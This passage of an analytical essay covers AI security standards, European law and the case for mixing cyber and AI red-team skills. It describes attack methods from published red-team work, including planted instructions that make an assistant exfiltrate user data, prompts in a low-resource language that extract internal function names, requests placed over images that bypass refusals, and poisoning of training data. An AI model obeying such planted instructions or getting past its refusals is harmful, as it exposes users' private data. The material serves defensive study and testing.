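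ETSI adopted the next version, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. In EN 304 223, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

Much of the guidance in these standards is ordinary security practice, such as keeping an inventory, limiting permissions and publishing a way to report vulnerabilities. Other items address problems specific to models.

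| Problem | What EN 304 223 says |
|---|---|
| Public training data may contain poison that nobody finds until later | Developers shall document where the data came from, and should record at least the source and the time of collection |
| Customers can learn about a model by querying it | Developers shall protect interfaces offered to outsiders, for example by limiting the rate of queries, and should check whether answers reveal training data |
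| A large update may change behaviour anywhere in the model | Developers should test the updated model as if it were new |
| Some flaws have no patch | Developers shall make contingency plans and tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators shall tell users |

The entry on public data is useful for the 250-document attack because, if someone later reports a poisoned website, a record of addresses and dates shows whether the developer collected pages from it. The email vendor could likewise record the sender and date of every message in its training mail.

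The standard is less convincing on adversarial attacks. It requires developers to ensure that their systems "withstand" them, but a later item states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems regardless of the controls used. The failures of 2018 and 2025 make the second statement more believable. A vendor that follows the standard honestly would have to interpret "withstand" as limiting the damage.

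The documents also differ in how soon they cover agents. ETSI's general wording already covers the email assistant's permissions, because it requires that an AI system have only the access to other systems that its function needs. NIST's more detailed approach has to cover one kind of system at a time, starting with predictive AI. Jesse Dunietz, who works on AI standards at NIST, points out in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* that organisations still use predictive systems widely. That is a fair reason to start there, but the email vendor must still wait for guidance on agents. In early 2026, Schlenoff reported that no consensus standards for agents existed.

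### Where the privacy documents are

The security documents cover attacks that reveal personal data in much more detail than harm from authorised use. ETSI recommends including membership inference in threat models. It also requires operators to tell users how the system will use their data, including for retraining. That requirement doesn't cover people who aren't users, such as a landlord whose emails the vendor used to train a model.

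ETSI also requires operators to log system and user actions. On privacy, it only reminds organisations that they may have duties under data protection law. A vendor could satisfy the standard by recording every prompt in full and still break the GDPR's rule on data minimisation.

NIST's outline includes more about privacy because SP 800-53 already does. Besides 11 worked examples, the outline lists 48 candidates, at least eight of which concern personal data, including consent, minimising personal data in training and differential privacy. The SP 800-53 control on differential privacy specifies adding random noise to results, but not how much.

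To judge the amount, the vendor would have to consult a separate NIST document, SP 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, published in 2025. It explains how to assess a claim but doesn't set a universal value of ε. An evaluator also has to consider the unit of protection, errors in the software and who can access the raw data. VaultGemma's guarantee for each sequence showed that the unit matters a great deal. A control that required only the use of differential privacy would not address the unit.

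ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, also split the subject between two projects, ISO/IEC 27090 on security threats to AI systems and ISO/IEC 27091 on privacy. Separate documents let each group of specialists go into detail, and a privacy standard can cover cases like Ben's, where there is no attacker. But training-data extraction falls under both, so the vendor could end up running two sets of tests on the same model with different pass criteria.

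### What European law requires

Three legal provisions matter most. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. Articles 25 and 32 of the GDPR cover any use of personal data under that law, whether or not it involves AI.

| | AI Act, Article 15 | GDPR, Article 25 | GDPR, Article 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Organisations that decide why and how to use personal data | Those organisations and the companies that process data for them |
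| What it requires | Suitable accuracy and resistance to errors and attacks, including poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality | Principles such as data minimisation built into the design, and by default only the data each purpose needs | Security that suits the risk, with measures such as encryption, recovery and regular testing |
| When it applies | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Since 25 May 2018 | Since 25 May 2018 |

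The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The email assistant probably isn't a high-risk system when staff use it to find invoices. A system that ranks job applicants normally is, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk area. A client that turned the assistant into a tool for screening applicants could take on the provider's duties, including those in Article 15. The GDPR already applies to both uses.

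Article 15 of the EU AI Act lists attacks that most security engineers wouldn't have known a decade ago, but it requires measures only "where appropriate" and sets no acceptable attack success rate. Article 32 of the GDPR doesn't mention models, but it can cover a model that reveals its training data, because the article's security duty includes keeping personal data confidential. Whether it does depends largely on whether the model counts as anonymous under the EDPB's tests.

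Ben's lost project falls mainly under Article 25 and the GDPR's other rules on using personal data.

Standards can make such general duties more precise. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one the European Commission has requested and officially listed, is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. EN 304 223 does not appear to have that status. It refers to the Act only to match its own roles to the Act's, and its entry in the Estonian catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link it to any directive or regulation. The vendor could therefore follow every item in the standard and still have to show separately that a hiring product complies with Article 15.

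### Do such documents change practice?

It is too early to measure the effect of the new documents. NIST has not published a complete overlay, and the deadline for adopting the European standard nationally passed only in September 2026. NIST's companion guide to managing cybersecurity risks from AI, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is also still a draft.

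Experience with older standards suggests that whether a company must follow one depends more on its contracts than on the document itself. NIST says the overlays are voluntary. SP 800-53 is also voluntary for most private companies, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that US procurement rules and the government's approval scheme for cloud services require contractors to implement it. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that the guide on AI risks could also gain force, because regulators and people suing a company could use it to judge whether the company took reasonable care. This is a forecast by a law firm with clients to advise, but the history of SP 800-53 makes it plausible.

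Purely voluntary documentation has done worse, judging by the missing and incomplete model cards in the 2022 study that Appel cited.

A contract can enforce only what an auditor can check. For the email vendor, an auditor can confirm that the training program has its own account, that the vendor publishes fingerprints of its model files, and that it records the source of each training message. These measures would probably improve an average company's security. To check a requirement such as "withstand adversarial attacks" or "prevent exfiltration", the auditor needs a test result, which depends on how hard the testers tried. MetaSecAlign, for example, looked nearly secure in its designers' own tests but failed almost completely when Nasr and colleagues attacked it.

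Standards bodies could reduce this problem without choosing a particular defence. They could require test reports to state what the testers knew about the system, how many attempts they made, whether they adapted the attack to the defence, and what they could achieve once they had fooled the model. An auditor could then reject a test that used only a fixed list of old attacks, even if nobody can yet say what attack success rate is low enough. Buyers could write the same requirements into their contracts now.

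## Red teams, skills and the case for knowing both fields

An auditor who reads a security test result also needs to know who ran the test. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and most red teams have learned to attack either software or models. The email vendor could hire one team of each kind, look for people who know both subjects, or train the staff it already has. The usual argument for combining the two kinds of knowledge goes like this:

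1. An AI product consists of one or more models inside a lot of ordinary software.
2. Attackers use whichever part is weakest, and can combine weaknesses in several parts.
3. Specialists make predictable mistakes about the part they don't know.
4. So somebody who defends or tests the product has to know both.

Few people would dispute that AI products mix models with ordinary software, and EchoLeak exploited both in a single attack. The claim about specialists needs more evidence, because it concerns what people know and how they work. The conclusion is also vague, since it could mean that every engineer needs training in both fields or only that engineers from the two fields need to talk to each other.

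These mistakes mostly come from habits that work well in the specialist's own field. A security engineer used to patching may block the wording of one prompt injection and close the ticket, or treat the flaw as a kind of SQL injection. A machine-learning engineer used to benchmarks may report that the model resisted 99% of attacks without asking which mailboxes the tool runner can open.

### Two groups of testers who rarely meet

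Sinha and colleagues base their case on a review that most of them helped to write. It covers 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional cyber red teams, and compares them by the stages of a conventional test. Before the test, the testers and the system's owner agree on goals and rules. The testers then scan for machines and services they can reach, analyse them for vulnerabilities, and exploit what they find.

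None of the cyber papers recorded a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported the preliminary agreement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or conventional exploitation.

The split is probably this clean partly because of what people publish. A researcher who finds a new jailbreak can write a paper about it without mentioning a client or a network. Cyber red teams work mostly for clients who don't want their weaknesses published, and until recently many of those clients had no AI worth attacking. The review is good evidence that the two groups write for different readers, but weaker evidence about what testers do at work.

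Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, which has already absorbed the internet, cloud services and connected devices. They think AI testers would gain three things from this:

- *Rules of engagement* are a written agreement on what the testers may touch, what they must report and what legal protection they have.
- *Realistic attackers* matter because some jailbreak researchers never ask whether a web search would have given the attacker the same content.
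- *Maintained tools* already exist for conventional testing, while most tools for testing AI are research code that nobody keeps up to date.

In return, cyber testers would learn to look for failures that don't come from a faulty line of code and may appear in only some attempts.

The opposing view is that each group should concentrate on its own problems. This view also lies behind the proposal for separate disclosure centres, and some of its supporters want separate bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route, that parts which are safe on their own can be unsafe together, and that good controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts.

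That reply is convincing for a product like the email assistant, but less so for a chatbot that encourages a depressed user to harm himself, because network scanning will not find that problem. Sinha and colleagues accept that testers need psychologists for such cases, and chemists or virologists for questions about weapons. The term "AI red team" currently covers testing for both attacks on systems and harmful content, and the case for merging with cyber teams is much stronger for the first.

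### Microsoft's tests of 100 products

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, building on its existing red teams, so its testers had conventional security skills from the start. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations up to October 2024.

One of the products processed videos. The testers scanned its backend services and found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a widely used open-source video program. They uploaded a specially written playlist file, which made the server send requests to machines inside the company's network and return details about them. This was server-side request forgery, the same kind of flaw that let EchoLeak's data out through Teams. The product's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access.

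The model had no part in this attack. A security engineer could have found the flaw with standard methods, but a machine-learning specialist who only sent the model adversarial examples could have missed it. The attack is also a counterexample to the pattern in the literature review, because an AI red team reported both scanning and conventional exploitation.

Another operation needed both kinds of knowledge. The testers got an assistant to reveal the names of internal Python functions by writing prompts in a language with little text online. They then planted instructions in outside text that made the assistant write a script calling those functions. When the script ran, it sent out private user data. Someone who knew only about models might have stopped at the function names, which look harmless, while someone who knew only about software might not have thought of changing the language.

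Testers who understand models also know which attacks to skip. Large models can often read instructions encoded in base64, but small ones may not understand the encoding, so testing them with it wastes time. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series were generally better at following instructions, which they warn may also make a model easier to jailbreak. A security engineer might reasonably have expected the more capable version of a product to be safer.

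A tester can usually reproduce a conventional security flaw, explain it and judge its severity. When a model gives a harmful answer, the tester may not know why, or how often the same prompt would produce it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues chose five case studies to illustrate their lessons, and they don't say how many of the 80 operations succeeded through ordinary software and how many through the model. Their paper therefore shows that both routes occur in real products, but not which is more common.

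### Do attackers need to understand machine learning?

One objection to the case for knowing both fields is that attackers can succeed with very little machine learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well as attacks that compute gradients, and sometimes better. Gradient methods take a lot of computing power and usually need the model's weights, which most companies don't release. In one of their tests, a model that reads both pictures and text usually refused written requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers placed the same request over a picture.

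They also cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that had got past a machine-learning phishing detector, possibly on purpose. The attackers had cropped, masked or stretched company logos. To do this, they needed to know what a victim would still recognise, which takes skill at deception more than mathematics.

The 2025 contest that Nasr and colleagues ran further supports the objection, since its human participants beat every scenario with limited information. But the objection is about breaking things, and a company defending its product also has to know whether a fix will last, which takes someone who can design an adaptive attack. A tester who had only pasted old jailbreaks from a forum would probably have agreed with MetaSecAlign's designers, whose defence looked nearly secure until others adapted their attacks to it.

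Several attacks on privacy also require expertise. Recovering the last layer of a commercial model, or extracting deleted text by comparing two versions of its weights, takes more than trying odd phrases. Attackers who can do this are rarer, and for now most companies are more at risk from simple tricks such as stretching a logo. But a vendor that promises customers it can remove their mail from a model has to consider expert attackers too.

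### Schneier's comparison with code-breaking

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who writes about security, makes a broader objection. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, he compares the field to cryptanalysis, or code-breaking, in the 1990s. Academics were publishing clever mathematical attacks on ciphers, but people who wanted encrypted information usually attacked the computers, programs and users around the cipher instead, which was much easier.

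Schneier expects conventional hacking to be a bigger threat to machine-learning systems than adversarial examples. Researchers once made a 3D-printed turtle that a model classified as a gun from any angle. Schneier points out that someone who hacked into the system could swap the labels "turtle" and "gun", which would be far easier and would work even against a model that no adversarial example could fool. On this view, a company should spend most of its effort on conventional security.

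Schneier sees limits to the comparison. An eavesdropper who can break a cipher can record everyone's traffic and decrypt it later, while a hacker has to attack one computer at a time. Good cryptography therefore forces even intelligence agencies to choose their targets. Attacks on models fall somewhere between breaking ciphers and hacking computers. They use the system through its normal interface, which is safer for the attacker than breaking in, and they may scale better than hacking. He also considers machine learning far less mathematically sound than cryptography, and wants research on attacking it to continue.

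For agents, he seems to be right about the remedies, since the most dependable fixes for EchoLeak were in ordinary software. He is less right about how attackers get in. Swapping the labels on a classifier requires a break-in, but the email assistant's model gives a stranger an easy route to the conventional system, because the stranger can reach the model by sending a message and the model can then use the employee's permissions.

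Attackers also attack a model directly when its decision is worth money. Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, mention criminals who got past the facial recognition of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, to impersonate its customers. They also mention attackers who poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, so that it labelled harmless files as malware.

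Schneier expected the science of machine-learning security to settle down as cryptography had, leaving the surrounding software as the weak link. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly predict that prompt injection will become like buffer overflows, which still occur but which engineers now largely contain. This could happen, but it hadn't by late 2025, when twelve published defences failed against adaptive attacks. Cryptographers also had the advantage of an exact definition of breaking a cipher, and nobody has an equally exact definition of an assistant doing what its user meant.

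### What practitioners knew

The argument for combining the fields would be much weaker if specialists already understood each other's fields well. Several research groups have asked practitioners what they know.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a Microsoft study, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, or one person where the same person did both jobs. Ten were cybersecurity companies and most of the others worked in sensitive fields such as health, banking and government, so one would expect this group to be better prepared than most.

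Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they didn't have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, apparently by including the three government bodies that gave no usable answer. Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said such attacks seemed "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware.

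The interviews also showed that many security analysts wrongly assumed that popular machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch resisted adversarial attacks, because large companies published them. That assumption is fairly sensible for ordinary software, since a company can fix a library's bugs for everyone. But adversarial examples exploit weaknesses in the model each customer trains, which the library's publisher can't fix in advance.

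Siva Kumar and colleagues then asked which attack would hurt each organisation most. Ten answers were poisoning and six were model theft. Nobody chose attacks through software dependencies or the machine-learning supply chain. The LiteLLM attacker got in that way, and Microsoft's testers used FFmpeg in a similar way. The published answers add up to 29 for 28 organisations, so the counts contain at least one error, but the zeros are still striking.

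*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed machine-learning practitioners online. Appel reports that almost two-thirds rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the four kinds of attack in the questionnaire. Awareness rose with years of work in machine learning but did not vary with level of academic education or type of job.

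One later paper reports that the survey had 72 participants, while *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) reports 83. The smaller figure may come from a pilot study, which 73 people completed. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* also reports its own survey of 139 practitioners. According to Mink and colleagues, that survey showed that people's prior knowledge of machine-learning security affected how worried they were about attacks.

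Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and none reported monitoring a running model for attacks. Several believed that machine learning had nothing to do with security and privacy. Most of the available material on machine-learning security was research papers, and employers rarely required the participants to learn the subject.

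The interviews were meant to find obstacles and can't show what share of companies face each one. These studies date from 2020 to 2023, before most companies had agents, and practitioners may know more now. But the studies agree despite their different methods, and together they support the claim that machine-learning and security specialists knew little about each other's work.

### Twelve professionals and a miscalculated test

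In a more recent study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals. They reported that a background in cybersecurity was associated with concern about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning was not. This may suggest that security professionals notice a danger that machine-learning professionals miss.

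The published data don't support that conclusion. The tables behind it record how relevant participants thought security was to machine learning, not how much they worried about attacks. The answers were as follows.

| Participants | Extremely relevant | Moderately relevant | Relevant, but the fields don't depend on each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had studied security (7) | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Had not studied security (5) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
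| Had studied machine learning (4) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Had not studied machine learning (8) | 1 | 6 | 1 |

People who had studied security were less likely to call it extremely relevant, and people who had studied machine learning were more likely to. (The appendix labels the machine-learning table inconsistently, so even the last two rows are a little uncertain.)

The statistics are also wrong. Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a table at least as unlikely as the one observed. This is the sum of the probabilities of the observed table and of every table no more likely, but they calculated only the probability of the observed table. They got 0.035 for security education and 0.056 for machine learning. Because the customary limit is 0.05, they reported a link for security and none for machine learning.

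The complete test gives p-values of 0.072 for security and 0.067 for machine learning, which are nearly the same and both above 0.05. For privacy education, the paper reports a link with a p-value of 0.001, but its own formula gives 0.18 and the complete test gives about 0.73.

Even a correct calculation on 12 people would prove very little. If one person who had studied security had answered "extremely" instead of "moderately", the security result would have moved from 0.072 to 0.15. Kakkad and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to represent the industry and that many participants had ties to Carnegie Mellon University. They recruited some of the 12 at a conference for women in cybersecurity, where people presumably already thought security mattered. This study shouldn't count as evidence for either side.

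### One expert in both, or a mixed team

Even if the specialists' gaps are real, the vendor doesn't have to find people who are experts in both fields. Sinha and colleagues instead recommend adding AI expertise to a cyber red team, or security expertise to an AI red team.

The way software companies learned security is a useful precedent. In July 2001, a worm called Code Red spread through Microsoft's web server because of an error in a single line of code. The following January, according to Siva Kumar and colleagues, Microsoft stopped writing new software for two months to fix known security bugs, and paired security experts with developers. This led to a routine called the Security Development Lifecycle, which spread to more than a hundred organisations. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software.

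Those products changed in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be credited to the routine. But Microsoft gave its developers rules, tools and someone to ask, and the products improved without those developers becoming security researchers.

Employing the right people is not enough, however. In the companies that Mink and colleagues studied, the machine-learning and security teams hardly communicated, and it was often unclear who was responsible for defending the model. They also cite a survey of app developers in which working with a security expert was a key factor in more frequent security updates, though fewer than a quarter of the developers had access to one. In experiments that Boenisch and colleagues describe, programmers took security measures much more often when explicitly asked to, and knowing about good practice didn't guarantee secure code.

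This evidence favours a mixed team with clear duties over a search for the rare people who know both fields. But even in a mixed team, some failures belong to neither specialist. The leak caused by removing near-duplicates before private training is an example, because neither step was faulty by itself. In the email assistant, the machine-learning engineer might rely on the mail server to stop suspicious messages, while the security engineer relies on the model's training to make it ignore planted instructions. Both have done their own jobs, but a planted instruction could still make the assistant forward the mailbox.

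At least one person therefore has to follow a request from the stranger's email through the model, the tool runner and the mail server, and into any later training data. She needs to recognise when a colleague's assumption is false, but she needn't be able to write an operating system exploit or prove a theorem about differential privacy. In a small company she may well be the only specialist, and will then need outside help for the harder tests.

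It is hard to say how best to train such people. Kakkad and colleagues tried capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden text. They gave 15 students two 15-minute challenges. In the first, players fed a text classifier examples until it became confident about six product categories, and 12 of the 15 succeeded. In the second, they had to poison a bakery chatbot's training data so that it confused one cookie with another product, and nobody succeeded.

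Afterwards more students agreed that machine learning and security were connected. But they were all volunteers who already liked security or such contests, ten of the 15 specialised in information security, and there was no comparison group. A follow-up some months later would have been more informative, especially if it had included machine-learning students, who, judging by the interviews, need the lesson at least as much.

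None of these studies measured whether companies with mixed teams or staff trained in both fields suffer fewer successful attacks, which is the result that matters most to the vendor. The case for combining the fields therefore rests on individual attacks like EchoLeak, on the experience of testers and on what practitioners say about their own gaps. The case is reasonable, but the vendor can't use it to work out how much to pay for the second skill.

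### What a privacy specialist adds

Privacy expertise gets less attention in this debate, partly because people expect the security team to cover it. When Siva Kumar and colleagues spoke to developers and security staff, a bank told them it wanted to protect the information about clients and employees in its models but had no plan for doing so. Boenisch and colleagues found that practitioners knew less about methods for protecting privacy in machine learning than about other security measures. They were also unsure how to apply the GDPR to their work, and a penetration tester is unlikely to be able to advise them on that.

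A privacy specialist would also change what the red team looks for. Bullwinkel and colleagues' testers sometimes imitate ordinary users with no bad intentions. In one test, they played a user in distress. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of people at work without mentioning gender, repeated each request 50 times, and counted how often it drew men and women.

The same method would work for Ben, who lost a project because the assistant used his message about a hospital stay. The testers could give the assistant two copies of Anna's mailbox that are identical except for that message, ask it many times who should lead the project, and compare how often it recommends him. A difference would reveal the problem even if the answers never mention his health. A conventional red team has no reason to run this test, because the case involves no attacker and no data leaves the company.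 A machine-learning engineer could easily run it but might not think of it.

Testing can invade people's privacy. A red team that attacks the assistant while it is connected to real mailboxes will read real mail, and its report may quote the most sensitive messages to prove that an attack worked. The rules of engagement should therefore cover personal data as well as machines. In most cases the testers can use invented mailboxes. When they need real ones, perhaps to check whether the model has memorised customers' mail, the rules should specify who may see the results and when the testers must delete them.
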